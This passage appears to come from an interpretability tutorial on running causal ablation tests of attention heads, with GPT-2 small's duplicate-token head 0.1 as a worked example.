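6. Before describing the head's function in general, look at its behavior on unrelated text.

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives a simple measure for the fifth step. If $t$ is the score after removing the chosen heads and $\bar r$ is the average score after removing equally many random heads from the same layers, the effect is

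$$E = \bar{r} - t$$

The study measures this on examples that played no part in choosing the heads.

The software must also remove only the chosen head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the common mistake of setting part of an attention layer's final output to zero. The output matrix has mixed all the heads by that point, so no part of the result belongs to one head. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) instead sets a head's weighted values to zero before the output matrix, which leaves the other heads unchanged.

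A causal test can take little compute. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) scores retrieval heads with two forward passes per example, one on the original document and one with the evidence replaced by text from another document.

### Head 0.1 as an example

Head 0.1 in GPT-2 small attends from the second "John" to the first. This pattern supports the hypothesis that the head is related to repetition. The head also scores high on repeated random tokens. Because that test used different text, the result supports a broader claim about where the head attends.

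The claim about a route needs more. This head is in the first layer, so the first "John" contains only the name and its position. Ignoring the normalisation scale, the head's output from that source splits into two parts:

$$A\,W_{OV}\,(\text{name} + \text{position}) = A\,W_{OV}\,\text{name} + A\,W_{OV}\,\text{position}$$

This makes it possible to test whether the duplicate-token heads copy information about position, which Wang and colleagues left open. An analyst could replace only the position part with that of the slot where "Mary" appears, then pass the change only to the values of the S-inhibition heads. If the head passes on position, the logit difference should fall, and replacing only the name part should have much less effect. The same test would work for head 0.10 because it is also in the first layer.

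The evidence so far doesn't show that head 0.1 is necessary. In Wang and colleagues' restoration test, 0.10 recovered almost as much of the logit difference as 0.1 did, so each head can apparently make up for much of the other's absence. Testing necessity requires removing 0.1 from the full model, first alone and then together with 0.10 and 3.0, and comparing each result with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. If only the joint removal does much damage, the signal these heads carry is necessary but 0.1 itself is not.
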